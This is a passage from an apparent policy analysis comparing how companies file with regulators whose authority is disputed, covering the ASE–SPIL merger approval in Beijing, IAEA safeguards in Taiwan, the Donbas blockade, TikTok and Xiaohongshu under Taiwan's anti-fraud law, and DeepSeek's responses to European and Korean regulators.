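| Taiwan Fair Trade Commission | 29 July 2016 | Cleared on 16 November 2016 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | After the June 2016 agreement | Cleared on 15 May 2017 |
| China's Ministry of Commerce | 25 August 2016; again on 6 June 2017 | Approved with conditions on 24 November 2017 |

ASE and SPIL (2016) jointly announced the Taiwanese clearance, and the law firm Gibson Dunn (2017) describes the Chinese review. The Chinese review has a fixed maximum length, which would have run out on 11 June 2017. A few days earlier, the companies withdrew their notification and submitted a new one, which started a new review period. The ministry approved the merger five days before the second deadline, fifteen months after the first filing.

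The ministry was concerned about the Chinese market, where SPIL ranked first and ASE fifth. Together they would have held 25% to 30% of it. Many Chinese customers relied on both companies and would have needed six months to two years to switch to another supplier. The ministry could therefore base its authority on the merger's effects in China without mentioning Taiwan's status.

ASE (2017) listed the conditions in an announcement to investors. For 24 months the two companies had to stay separate competitors, with their own management, finances, staff, prices, sales, capacity and purchasing. The holding company could receive dividends and financial information and coordinate research, but had to give up most of its other rights as a shareholder. ASE and SPIL also promised not to discriminate between customers or stop them from switching suppliers.

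Beijing thus decided for two years how two Taiwanese companies could run their businesses, including in Taiwan. No authority has yet demanded this much of an AI developer through a registration form. ASE and SPIL had offered the commitments themselves to win approval, and other Taiwanese companies had accepted such terms before them. In 2013, according to Gibson Dunn, the ministry allowed the chip designers MediaTek and MStar to merge on condition that part of MStar's business stay independent for 36 months.

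According to Gibson Dunn, the ASE conditions would expire automatically, unlike those in earlier Chinese decisions of this kind. Yet ASE Technology Holding's *PRC's Anti-Monopoly Bureau Lifts Restrictive Conditions On ASE and SPIL* (2020) announced that the Chinese authority had lifted them in March 2020, 28 months after the approval. The conditions' 24-month term may have started only when the holding company was formed. Either way, the company waited to hear from the authority before it told investors that the two businesses could cooperate more closely.

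The companies needed no intermediary to deal with the mainland regulator, although Taiwan has the semi-official Straits Exchange Foundation for such dealings. They did not need agreed names for the two governments either. The 2020 announcement has the dateline "Taipei, Taiwan, R.O.C.", for Republic of China, and calls the regulator an agency of the "People's Republic of China". In a joint statement after the 2017 approval, ASE and SPIL thanked the "cross-strait" authorities, a term that covers both governments without ranking them.

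Taiwan's competition authority also uses more than one name. It contributed to the OECD's *Agency Decision-Making in Merger Cases* (2016) as "Chinese Taipei". In the same month, it cleared ASE's merger at home under the name Taiwan Fair Trade Commission.

### Nuclear inspections in Taiwan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, begin with notifications in which a government declares what material and equipment it has. Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find. Taiwan has remained in this system although it lost its IAEA membership in 1971.

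The United States supplied Taiwan's nuclear programme under a 1955 agreement and at first also inspected it. In 1964 the two governments transferred inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) through a trilateral agreement. All three signed a replacement on 6 December 1971, after the UN had given China's seat to Beijing and shortly before the IAEA did the same. The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) calls Taiwan the Republic of China throughout.

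Under the agreement, the agency keeps an inventory of the material, equipment and facilities it safeguards for each government. When the United States sends nuclear fuel to Taiwan, the two governments jointly notify the agency, normally within two weeks of the fuel's arrival. The notice describes the fuel's composition, form and quantity and names the sender and recipient. The agency then has 30 days to confirm that it has listed the fuel or to say that it cannot safeguard it.

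Taiwan reports on its own to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when its reactors produce plutonium. It must also notify the IAEA before moving listed material to a facility the agency has not yet accepted. Once a year, the IAEA sends Taiwan and the United States the inventories for both, so the United States can see what Taiwan has declared.

The agreement also provides for the agency's withdrawal. The United States suspended its right to inspect an item while the item stayed on the agency's inventory. If the agency could no longer do its work, the item would come off the inventory and the United States could inspect it again. Beijing would therefore have gained little by forcing the agency out, because American inspectors could have taken its place.

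A few months later, Aninoiu (1972), a Romanian diplomat in Vienna, reported in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* that agency officials were planning an inspection in Taiwan for May or June, under American pressure. The agency's head wanted to consult Beijing in person. According to the telegram, the agency was willing to inspect "in a tacit manner" while giving the Chinese government all the details. Telling Beijing in advance would let it object without requiring it to sign anything. The telegram records the officials' intentions but not Beijing's reply.

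When the United States switched recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979, the Taiwan Relations Act kept the 1971 agreement in force. The accompanying agreement on nuclear trade had to be replaced by 2014. The White House sent Congress a new text concluded between two nominally unofficial bodies, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office. Each signed on behalf of "the authorities it represents". Government agencies on both sides do the practical work as "designated representatives", which lets America's energy department deal with Taiwan's nuclear regulator without either government appearing as a party.

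Taiwan has also extended the arrangement without signing a new treaty. *IAEA*, by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, states that the commission has kept a liaison officer at Taiwan's unofficial mission in Austria since 1995. In 1998 it exchanged letters with the IAEA to accept the more intrusive checks that member states agree to by signing an additional protocol. A 2025 IAEA report covers Taiwan in a footnote that reads "And Taiwan, China". In the next footnote, the agency states that the names in the report imply no opinion. This general disclaimer lets it avoid making a separate one for Taiwan.

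The arrangement has kept information flowing for more than fifty years, but it did not by itself stop Taiwan from secretly pursuing nuclear weapons research in the 1970s and 1980s. The research relied partly on a reactor that had been under a separate agreement since 1969, published in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969). American pressure ended the work and led to the reactor's closure in 1988. Taiwan depended on the United States for reactor fuel and defence, which gave Washington leverage that no AI regulator has over a foreign developer. Officials did the filing, as they did with the flight plans that Taipei sent to Beijing, so the case is weak evidence of how private companies would behave.

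### The Donbas companies

Armed separatists backed by Russia took over part of Ukraine's industrial Donbas region in 2014 and declared two "people's republics". Many of the largest mines and steelworks there belonged to the steelmaker Metinvest and the energy company DTEK, both controlled by the businessman Rinat Akhmetov. These mines and steelworks stayed registered in Ukraine and paid taxes to Kyiv, although separatist forces controlled the area around them.

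Trains with permits from the Ukrainian security forces carried coal across the front line to Ukrainian power stations and iron ore in the other direction. The separatists let this continue because the plants paid tens of thousands of local people. No treaty or regulation set out what the companies owed each side, and no outside body supervised the trade.

In late January 2017 Ukrainian war veterans and several members of parliament blocked the railway lines, arguing that the trade financed the enemy. The government criticised the blockade because Ukraine needed the coal, but did not break it up. On 27 February the separatist leaders threatened to take over the plants unless the blockade ended by 1 March. They also demanded that the companies register with the republics and pay taxes there.

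Metinvest and DTEK could not agree to this without breaking Ukrainian law, because Kyiv regarded the republics as terrorist organisations and could have prosecuted the payments as financing terrorism. The separatists seized about forty enterprises at the beginning of March. On 15 March Kyiv banned freight traffic across the line. This formalised the blockade it had opposed seven weeks earlier.

### Which conditions mattered

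Five features could explain why the other arrangements lasted, but few are present in every case, and the Donbas companies had some of them too.

| Condition | Cyprus | Transnistria | Taiwanese mergers | Taiwan safeguards | Donbas to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state intermediary | Chamber of Commerce | None | None | Unofficial institutes, alongside the IAEA | None |
| Agreed names | Largely | No; Moldova chose the term | No; each side uses its own | Only in part | No |
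| Benefit to both sides | Yes, but small | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tolerance by both governments | Yes | Yes, with protests | Yes | Yes | Until early 2017 |
| Narrow technical content | Yes | At first | No | Yes | No |

A *non-state intermediary* helps when a document would otherwise carry an unrecognised government's signature, as in Cyprus. Transnistrian exporters and Taiwanese chip companies have managed without one, because a private company is a non-state body and can file in its own name. The lack of an intermediary therefore cannot fully explain the Donbas failure, but an outside body might have given the two sides somewhere to take complaints before anyone blocked the railway.

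Agreeing on names matters less than using names that each side can interpret in its own way. Taipei still reports to an agency that calls it "Taiwan, China", a name Taipei does not use for itself. Moldova alone chose the term "provisional registration". In the Donbas, names caused little trouble while the companies were registered only in Ukraine. When the separatists demanded that the companies register with them, the companies had to say whose law they accepted, and no wording could have satisfied both sides.

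Both sides benefited from trade in the Donbas. Kyiv got coal and taxes, and the separatists got wages for their population. The trade collapsed even though it was worth far more than the €14.4 million of goods that crossed the line in Cyprus. The benefits went to the government, the companies and their workers, while the veterans who blocked the trains saw only the harm. Shared benefit may be necessary, since AI companies would not otherwise bother to file notifications, but it was not enough to sustain trade in the Donbas.

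*Tolerance by both governments* most clearly separates the arrangements that lasted from the one that failed. Tolerance does not require approval. The authorities in Tiraspol, for example, denounced Moldova's duties but let their companies pay them. The government in Kyiv tolerated the trade, but could not or would not restrain citizens who opposed it. Anyone else able to stop an arrangement must therefore tolerate it too. For a company's filing, that might include legislators, the press or the company's own employees.

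The merger case is the closest parallel to a Chinese developer registering in Taipei, although there a Taiwanese company filed in Beijing. Taiwan's government apparently raised no obstacle to ASE's filing, and ASE reported the result through Taiwan's own stock exchange. The case provides no evidence that Beijing would be as tolerant of a Chinese developer, and Beijing has far more ways than Taipei to punish a company that embarrasses it.

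*Narrow technical content* gives opponents of an arrangement less to attack. They can rarely rally the public against a customs document or a list of fuel rods, whereas the Donbas trade involved coal, taxes and thousands of jobs in wartime. But Beijing's conditions for ASE and SPIL were broad and still held for more than two years, and the Transnistrian arrangement has survived so far even though Moldova keeps widening it. Narrow content probably makes an arrangement easier to start and defend, but these cases do not show that it is necessary.

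The Donbas case suggests a sixth condition, that *neither side makes companies choose between the two*. Transnistrian companies can appear in both registers because neither Chișinău nor Tiraspol requires them to leave the other's register. ASE could comply with both Taiwan's competition authority and Beijing's because Taiwan had cleared the merger without conditions. Metinvest and DTEK could no longer comply with both sides once the separatists demanded taxes and Ukraine treated paying them as a crime.

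Ownership may also have made a difference. The Donbas plants belonged to businesses based on the other side of the line, so the separatists could seize them without harming their own supporters. Tiraspol would have to act against Sheriff, a local company.

Five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since four of them attract attention because they lasted. Arrangements that failed in their first months leave few records. The one failure here happened during a war, which may have caused it to fail whatever form it took.

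## Chinese platforms under Taiwan's representative rule

ASE and its merger partner were Taiwanese companies filing in Beijing. In the reverse direction, Taiwan has required two Chinese-founded social media platforms to name a local representative. TikTok filed, but Xiaohongshu did not respond. Because both faced the same unrecognised authority, they are the closest available comparison for a Chinese AI developer asked to register in Taipei.

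### What the Act requires

Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act came into force on 31 July 2024. It covers banks, telecoms companies, online shops and online advertising platforms, where fraudsters often find their victims. When the cabinet considered the draft, officials justified requiring agents in Taiwan by noting that many of the large platforms are based overseas, according to the Taipei Times.

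The platform duties apply only to companies that the Ministry of Digital Affairs designates. A platform qualifies if it carries a risk of fraudulent advertising and its monthly visitors exceed 5% of Taiwan's population (about 1.15 million people). In September 2024 the ministry designated Google, Meta, LINE and TikTok, which together ran six qualifying platforms. It added Meta's Threads a year later, the Taipei Times reported.

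A designated company with no presence in Taiwan must name a representative there and report the name to the ministry. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains that the representative can be a Taiwanese citizen, company or other body, and must also help the platform comply. According to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*, a law firm can serve as the representative, and the first four companies had until 31 October 2024 to report theirs. A foreign company can therefore meet the duty without opening an office.

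The other duties are heavier. Platforms must verify who pays for advertisements, write a fraud prevention plan and publish a transparency report every year. They have 24 hours to remove a fraudulent advertisement after an official notice and three days to give data to the police for an investigation. Most fines range from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about $320,000), but a severe breach can cost a platform NT$100 million and get it blocked.

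Under a separate power in Article 42, which has no size threshold, regulators and the police may order internet providers to restrict access to "fraud websites" in an emergency. Liberty Times' *小紅書封鎖程序遭疑擴權* (2025) summarises Article 42, which does not mention representatives.

### TikTok files through Singapore

The digital ministry designated TikTok's Singapore company, TikTok Pte. Ltd., which then reported a representative. The ministry accepted the representatives of LINE, Google and Meta between 12 and 17 December 2024, according to an investigation report by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog. On 25 December, according to the same report, the ministry asked TikTok for more information after comments from the Mainland Affairs Council, which handles Taiwan's policy towards China.

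Although TikTok filed through Singapore, it still faced a review that the American and Japanese companies seem to have avoided. The application was still pending in June 2025. An official told the Taipei Times that the economic ministry and the Mainland Affairs Council were helping to review it. The digital ministry had asked for more documents, the official said, but cooperation was "going smoothly".

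The six platforms had submitted their fraud prevention plans the month before, so TikTok gave Taiwan a substantive document before Taiwan had accepted its representative. TikTok kept its access to the market despite the delay. The digital ministry issued its first fine under the Act in May 2025, against Meta, over two advertisements.

TikTok's approval date is known only roughly. *Digital minister outlines Taiwan's TikTok regulation plan* (Lei, 2025) reports that the digital minister told legislators in October 2025 that his ministry had begun regulating TikTok, but this could have been true while the application was pending. Liu reports that the interior ministry said in early December that TikTok had appointed a representative. If "appointed" means approved, the approval came between 3 June and early December.

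The interior ministry's statement is good evidence that TikTok was cooperating, but weaker evidence of formal approval. The digital ministry decides on representatives, and the interior ministry had reason to present TikTok as compliant because it was defending its block on Xiaohongshu. The statement did not name the representative or mention any conditions.

TikTok had dealt with Taiwanese bodies before the Act. The Taipei Times reported that TikTok worked with the election commission before the January 2024 elections. According to the Control Yuan, TikTok had also been in contact since 2022 with iWIN, which handles complaints about online content harmful to children, and gave iWIN a dedicated reporting account in 2024. iWIN had no such channel to Xiaohongshu.

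### Letters to Shanghai

Xiaohongshu's operator, Xingyin Information Technology, is based in Shanghai. Taiwan's government used the Straits Exchange Foundation, its semi-official channel to the mainland, to reach the company. The foundation can deliver an official letter there without a Taiwanese ministry having to approach a mainland one.

Taiwan sent its first letter to Xingyin, Xiaohongshu's operator, on 14 October 2025, asking it to take corrective action and reply within 20 days, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan blocks Xiaohongshu amid fraud, security concerns* (2025). Xingyin had not replied when the interior ministry blocked the app on 4 December. Lai Cheng-yung, an anti-fraud official, said no large platform had ever ignored the government so completely, and that other large platforms could respond within 48 hours (Liberty Times, *史上首見 我方函文促改善 完全已讀不回*, 2025).

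The government sent two more letters through the foundation, on 30 December and 30 January, and again received no reply by the deadline, according to 聯合新聞網's *打詐中心：小紅書停止解析後 月平均詐騙件數減少73%*. In August 2026 the interior minister, Liu Shyh-fang, said her ministry was sending another registered letter and would welcome a written explanation. She said the foundation had sent two letters before the block, according to 聯合新聞網's *封鎖小紅書後詐騙件數降80％ 劉世芳：很有可能再屏蔽1年*, but the government's anti-fraud command centre lists only one. On 30 November the ministry extended the block indefinitely.

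The foundation gave Taiwan a neutral way to deliver its letters, but Taiwan wanted the reply addressed to its government. The command centre set three conditions for lifting the block. Xiaohongshu had to formally submit an improvement plan to the government of the Republic of China, reduce scam advertising and give investigators the data they needed, and correct the failures found in a security test. Beijing rejects the name "Republic of China" for Taiwan's government, so a mainland company could hardly use it in a filing without getting into trouble at home.

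The command centre may simply have been using Taiwan's official name, without expecting Xingyin to repeat it. A reply sent through the foundation and addressed to no government might have been enough to start talks, but Xingyin apparently never sent one.

A representative alone would not have ended the block. In Focus Taiwan's *Xiaohongshu must improve anti-fraud, cybersecurity measures* (2025), Ma Shih-yuan, the deputy interior minister, says the company must first explain how it moderates content and submit plans to improve. The block is incomplete. Internet providers stop translating the app's web addresses into the numbers computers use, which makes the app very slow, but people can get around this with a virtual private network (VPN).

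### Whether the representative duty applied to Xiaohongshu

Officials often gave Xiaohongshu's lack of a representative as a reason for blocking it, and Lai said every social media platform had to have one. But the police said the Act's duty to appoint a representative did not apply to Xiaohongshu. According to their statement, reported in the Liberty Times, the app had only 420,000 monthly visitors, or 1.8% of the population, when the digital ministry set its threshold in September 2024. The ministry had therefore not designated it, and the police relied on Article 42 alone.

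The police also said Xiaohongshu had more than 3 million users in Taiwan, well above the threshold. The two figures may measure different things, and the app grew quickly between the two counts. If the digital ministry had designated the app in 2025, as it did Threads, Xingyin would have faced a formal duty and probably fines before any block.

It is not clear that Xiaohongshu broke the rule that TikTok was following. It ignored a request for corrective action, and officials later described that silence as a refusal to appoint a representative. They also accused it of failing to register for tax, a separate requirement that Lai said applied because people could shop on the app.

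### What the fraud figures show

The interior ministry justified the block with police figures on fraud linked to Xiaohongshu.

| Period | Cases | Reported losses | Cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 950 | NT$132.9 million | 79 |
| January to November 2025 | 756 | NT$114.8 million | 69 |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | 55 | NT$15.2 million | 18 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are separate and add up to 1,706 cases and NT$247.7 million (about $7.9 million). Monthly cases and losses were both slightly lower in 2025 than in 2024, so the figures do not show a worsening emergency before the block. *Taiwan's Xiaohongshu Ban and the Trilemma of Platform Governance* (Chen, 2025) mistakenly treats the 2025 losses as part of the 2024 figure and concludes that fraud was rising sharply.

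The ministry reported 77.2% fewer fraud cases linked to the app and 71.5% lower losses in the 11 months after the block than in the 11 months before, according to The Straits Times. It put losses before the block at more than NT$125 million, although the police had first given NT$114.8 million for January to November 2025. Late reports from victims could explain the difference, and the fall in losses would be nearly as large with the lower figure.

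We should expect fraud on an app to fall when most people can no longer use it easily. The figures do not show how many fraudsters moved to other platforms, so we cannot conclude from them that the block reduced fraud in Taiwan overall. They also provide little evidence about whether a representative would have achieved the same result.

The government's best evidence that having a representative helps comes from Facebook. Lai said people had reported up to 180 scam cases a day on Facebook Marketplace in early 2025, and that the daily maximum had fallen to ten after Meta responded to an official letter and built a system to detect scams. Other measures may have contributed, but officials at least had someone at Meta to contact.

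### Objections in Taipei and Beijing

Taiwan's opposition objected to both the government's choice of target and the block itself. Cheng Li-wun, chair of the main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), asked why the government had blocked only Xiaohongshu when scams were also common on Facebook, LINE and other platforms. The police replied that those companies had representatives and followed the rules, and that Meta had paid three fines totalling NT$18.5 million that year for its failures, the Taipei Times reported. KMT legislator Lai Shyh-bao said that Taiwanese who had once mocked people in China for needing VPNs would soon need them too.

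Facebook was clearly a larger source of fraud than Xiaohongshu, whose 950 cases in 2024 would amount to less than six days of cases on Facebook Marketplace at its worst. But critics sometimes overstate the gap. In *Taiwan's Xiaohongshu Ban and Freedom of Expression* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Yinn-ching Lu and Shao-Kai Yang compare Xiaohongshu's 1,706 cases over two years with 22,015 on Facebook in a single month, and attribute both figures to the digital ministry's fraud reporting site.

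The police say the 1,706 cases were complaints to their anti-fraud hotline. Anyone can flag a suspicious message on the reporting site, which received 345,731 reports in its first year, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The comparison is therefore probably between complaints from victims and reports of suspicious posts.

Huang Kuo-chang, a legislator from the smaller Taiwan People's Party, argued that Article 42 covers fraud websites, not whole social media platforms. Liu, the interior minister, replied that the article allowed a general emergency measure against a service that had no presence in Taiwan or was breaking the law. Lu and Yang also doubt that the article supports a one-year block, and suggest a shorter one that would end if the company met clear targets. The indefinite extension strengthens their objection, because an emergency power is harder to justify the longer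 the government uses it.

In August 2026 a spokesperson for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office said Taiwan's ruling party had fabricated the fraud figures as a pretext for restricting mainland platforms, according to the Global Times. The spokesperson's reported complaint was about the block and the figures, and did not mention the demand for a representative. Beijing had little reason to raise that demand publicly, because that could have drawn attention to TikTok's compliance.

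### Permission from Taiwan's side

Taiwan asks foreign platforms to appoint representatives but makes this harder for Chinese ones. Ma said Xiaohongshu would need approval from the Mainland Affairs Council, the digital ministry or the economic ministry to appoint one. He called this an impasse but blamed it on the company's unwillingness to deal with Taiwan under Taiwanese law.

The restrictions predate the Act. In 2022 the Mainland Affairs Council said that Article 73 of Taiwan's law on relations with the mainland prohibited China-based social media companies, including TikTok, from opening branches in Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times. The council was responding to news that a company registered in 2019 as Tiktoktaiwan had just renamed itself ByteDance Taiwan. It wanted the authorities to investigate whether the company belonged to ByteDance in Beijing.

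A representative need not be a branch, and it is not clear that a company opens a branch by hiring a Taiwanese law firm to receive its mail. TikTok's application suggests that Taiwan will consider allowing a representative for a company that it once said could not open a branch. The Mainland Affairs Council reviewed the application although it came from a Singapore company, which suggests that officials look at who owns the applicant.

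A mainland company would therefore have to undergo a political review before it could comply. Reviewers might ask about ownership and data that the representative rule does not require the company to disclose, and Taiwan might still refuse. A Chinese AI developer could expect at least as much suspicion, because Taiwan already bars its government agencies, with few exceptions, from using DeepSeek.

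### Why the two companies acted differently

At least five differences between the companies could explain why only TikTok filed.

| Possible explanation | TikTok | Xiaohongshu |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate seat | Filed through a Singapore company | Operator in Shanghai |
| Value of the market | Nearly half of people surveyed had watched its content | About 3 million users, by the police count |
| Formal designation | Designated, with a deadline | Not designated when Taiwan blocked it |
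| Exposure to Beijing | Chinese parent, but the app operates outside the mainland | Main market on the mainland |
| Taiwan's permission rules | Review lasted more than five months | Would have needed permission; no known application |

TikTok's corporate seat in Singapore helped it avoid obstacles on the Chinese side. A Singapore company can write to Taipei so that no mainland company has to, and it can answer from records that Chinese limits on data disclosure don't cover. But companies can choose where to register subsidiaries, and Xingyin could perhaps have formed one abroad to deal with Taiwan. Its failure to do so may reflect how little it wanted the market.

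Advertising revenue probably mattered, although audience size is the only available guide to it. A Taiwanese government survey found that 47.5% of respondents had watched TikTok content by 2025, up from 18.7% in 2019, according to Focus Taiwan's *TikTok viewership surges in Taiwan, especially among young people* (2026). Xiaohongshu has hundreds of millions of users elsewhere, so Taiwan's 3 million are a small part of its business. Its continued silence after the block suggests that it did not consider regaining them worth the drawbacks of replying, but does not show what those drawbacks were.

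*Formal designation* could explain why Xingyin ignored the first letter. TikTok had a legal duty, a deadline and a schedule of fines, while Xingyin had a request delivered by an intermediary. Designation explains Xingyin's later silence less well, because by January 2026 the company knew that Taiwan would block the app and had two further chances to respond.

*Fear of Beijing* fits Xingyin's behaviour throughout, but no direct evidence supports it. TikTok applied even though ByteDance also has a large mainland business that Beijing could punish. Beijing might tolerate a filing from Singapore that it would not accept from Shanghai. Beijing might also have told Xingyin not to reply, or Xingyin might have assumed that Beijing would object and never asked.

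Taiwan's own rules may have led Xingyin to think applying was pointless. They cannot explain why it ignored letters asking for an improvement plan, which it could have sent without permission. Still, a company has less reason to start talking to the authorities if it expects them to reject its representative.

In the July 2025 security test by Taiwan's National Security Bureau, Xiaohongshu failed all 15 indicators and ByteDance's app failed 13, so the results do little to distinguish the two companies. Official sources disagree on whether the ByteDance app was TikTok or its mainland version, Douyin. If poor security had been enough for a block, Taiwan would have had grounds to block several Chinese apps.

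We cannot tell from one pair of companies which explanation matters most, because all five would lead us to expect TikTok to file and Xiaohongshu to stay silent. The explanations may also depend on each other. For example, TikTok's larger audience made it subject to designation and gave it more reason to endure a long review. The outcome also depended on Taiwan, which could have rejected TikTok's representative and left TikTok looking as non-compliant as Xiaohongshu.

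A more useful case would be a Shanghai-based platform that Taiwan had formally designated, with Taiwan agreeing in advance to approve its representative. If the company still did not reply, neither the lack of a formal duty nor Taiwan's permission rules could explain its silence. If it filed, being based in mainland China could not be an absolute barrier, and Xiaohongshu's silence would look more like a decision about one small market.

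## Companies that deny a foreign regulator's authority

Xiaohongshu never told Taiwan why it did not reply. Other companies have openly denied a foreign regulator's jurisdiction. DeepSeek did so in January 2025 but conceded many points within months. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, and 4chan, an American message board, have continued to deny foreign regulators' jurisdiction despite fines.

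### DeepSeek's first answer to Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 asking, among other things, what information it had used to train its R1 model. It also asked how DeepSeek informed any people whose personal data it had scraped from websites. The company had 20 days to answer, according to the Garante's press release *AI* (2025).

DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and was not subject to the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, but it left most of the questions unanswered. According to the order by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, the inadequate reply itself violated the GDPR, which obliges companies to cooperate with regulators. On 30 January the Garante banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect, and warned of criminal penalties.

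DeepSeek's legal argument was weak but not absurd. The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if the company offers goods or services to people there. According to the regulation's preamble, the fact that people in the EU can access a website is not enough to prove such an offer. Regulators look for further signs, such as the use of a local language. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English. The company later told Italy's competition authority that it had never advertised in Italy beyond posting news on its own social media channels.

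But the competition authority's decision, AGCM (2025), also records that people in Italy had been able to use DeepSeek's web chat since November 2023. DeepSeek released its app worldwide on 15 January 2025 and withdrew it from the Italian stores only after the Garante wrote. The withdrawal suggests that DeepSeek had entered the Italian market. Christakis and Raj report that every data protection authority that considered the denial rejected it, and that Italy's ban was still in force a year later.

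### Cooperation in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sent DeepSeek formal questions on 31 January, the day after Italy's ban. The Commission had to email them because DeepSeek had no representative in the country. This time DeepSeek admitted that it had failed to consider Korean legal requirements when it launched its service worldwide, and it did not deny that local law applied.

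The Commission found that DeepSeek had sent the full text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a company in the ByteDance group, without users' consent. DeepSeek said it did this for security and to improve the service, but the Commission considered it unnecessary to send the prompts. Christakis and Raj give the dates of the steps that followed.

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
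| 15 February | DeepSeek removes its app from Korean stores on the Commission's advice; existing users keep access |
| Late February | It has named a local representative |
| 17 March | It lets users refuse to have their prompts used for training |
| 28 March | It submits a privacy policy in Korean |
| 10 April | It blocks new transfers of prompts to Volcano Engine |
| 24 April | The Commission publishes its findings and recommends corrections |
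| 28 April | DeepSeek reports that it has complied, and the app returns |

The app was gone for about ten weeks, and DeepSeek accepted continuing supervision to get it back. The Commission's recommendations became binding once DeepSeek agreed to them, and the Commission planned to check the company's compliance at least twice a year.

DeepSeek did not extend all these changes to Europe. As of December 2025, its European privacy policy still gave users no clear way to opt out of having their prompts used for training, though they could invoke a general right to object.

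### DeepSeek names a European representative

On 14 February 2025, about two weeks after telling the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, that the GDPR did not apply to it, DeepSeek published a privacy policy with a supplement for Europe. The supplement gave a legal basis under the GDPR for each purpose for which DeepSeek used personal data. The company had begun to act as though the regulation applied, whatever it still told the regulator.

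DeepSeek took longer to name a representative. Luxembourg's regulator complained in early February that without one it was "difficult, if not impossible" for people to exercise their rights. The Greek authority opened its own investigation that month and on 21 May issued an interim ruling requiring DeepSeek to appoint a representative. A week later DeepSeek reported that it had appointed Prighter, a Viennese firm, and the authority closed the case the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Greece*.

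Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators may get faster results by ordering a company to do one specific thing than by investigating its practices broadly. The Greek case supports this, but the duty was unusually easy to meet because DeepSeek could hire a firm to receive its letters without changing its product or revealing anything about its model.

DeepSeek cooperated more with Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which opened a case in April 2025 because the chatbot did not adequately warn users about "hallucinations", false answers that a model presents as fact. DeepSeek argued that no developer could eliminate hallucinations and that its existing English notices were sufficient, but in September it attended a hearing and offered binding commitments that went beyond those notices. AGCM's *PS12942* (2025) shows that it filed them through the Milan office of the law firm Fieldfisher.

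DeepSeek promised permanent warnings in Italian and an Italian translation of its terms of use, which it would show by default to visitors with Italian internet addresses. The AGCM noted that this would be the first national version of DeepSeek's site. The company was offering to adapt its service to Italian users eight months after denying that it had entered the Italian market, and while the Garante still banned it from processing those users' data.

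The AGCM accepted the commitments in December without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026) announced the same outcome for two other chatbot companies, including France's Mistral. Much like a without-prejudice filing, such a settlement lets a company that disputes a regulator's claims do what the regulator wants without admitting a violation.

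But it does not protect the company from other regulators. Italy's communications authority refused to advise the AGCM on the case because it considered DeepSeek subject to its own powers under the EU's Digital Services Act, and it reserved the right to act separately.

### Berlin turns to the app stores

In Germany, DeepSeek was less cooperative. On 6 May 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked it to stop sending German users' data to China, meet the legal conditions for doing so, or withdraw its apps from the German stores. The apps worked in German and had German descriptions, so it would be hard for DeepSeek to argue that it was not offering its service in Germany.

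DeepSeek did none of the three. A news report carried by The Edge Singapore (2025) says it ignored the requests. But the commissioner, Meike Kamp, said DeepSeek had failed to provide convincing evidence that the data was adequately protected, which suggests that it had at least replied. Kamp could have fined the company but decided against it because she could not have collected the money in China.

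Instead, on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, platforms must promptly decide how to respond to such notices, but they do not have to agree with them. Apple and Google both have European subsidiaries that regulators can fine, which made them easier targets than a company in Hangzhou.

Both platforms refused to block the app. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection planned to challenge the refusals through the platforms' complaint procedures and could then go to an out-of-court dispute body, according to the office's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. The app was still in the German app stores in January 2026.

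Apple and Google had a respectable legal reason to refuse, though it is not clear that either relied on it. The Berlin regulator's notice accused DeepSeek of violating the GDPR's rules on transferring data abroad. Christakis and Raj point to official European guidance that those rules do not cover a foreign company that collects data directly from its users. DeepSeek might have violated other parts of the GDPR, but the regulator was asking Apple and Google to settle a question on which specialists disagree.

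Marine insurers acted much faster against ships that dealt with Iran because they risked American sanctions themselves. Apple and Google had no comparable reason to fear Berlin's notice. A binding order backed by a fine might have changed the result.

Even after a successful block, people could have kept using DeepSeek's website or running its open-weight models on their own computers, and some Chinese phones come with the app already installed. Pressure through app stores is more useful against a developer that depends on new users finding its app, which may be one reason DeepSeek worked to return to the Korean stores.

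### Why South Korea got more than Europe

Christakis and Raj offer three explanations for the difference, none of which DeepSeek has confirmed. One is that South Korea had more enforcement leverage, since the Commission had previously ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Losing a model could be worse for an AI developer than paying a fine, but the Commission had no obvious way to enforce such an order in Hangzhou. Italy also had a record of acting against AI companies, having blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024.

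Their second explanation is *accountability*. South Korea requires foreign companies with a local business unit to use it as their representative, whereas the EU lets them hire an outside firm. A regulator can reach a local subsidiary's staff and assets. This difference probably did not matter much to DeepSeek, which told the AGCM in September 2025 that it had no offices outside China. It had also named its Korean representative before South Korea tightened the rule in April.

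*Market incentives* fit the evidence better. Christakis and Raj suggest that South Korea may have been worth more to DeepSeek than any single European country, though they have no figures on the value of either market to the company. Market incentives would also explain why DeepSeek's concessions in Europe mostly involved documents and notices rather than changes to how it handled data.

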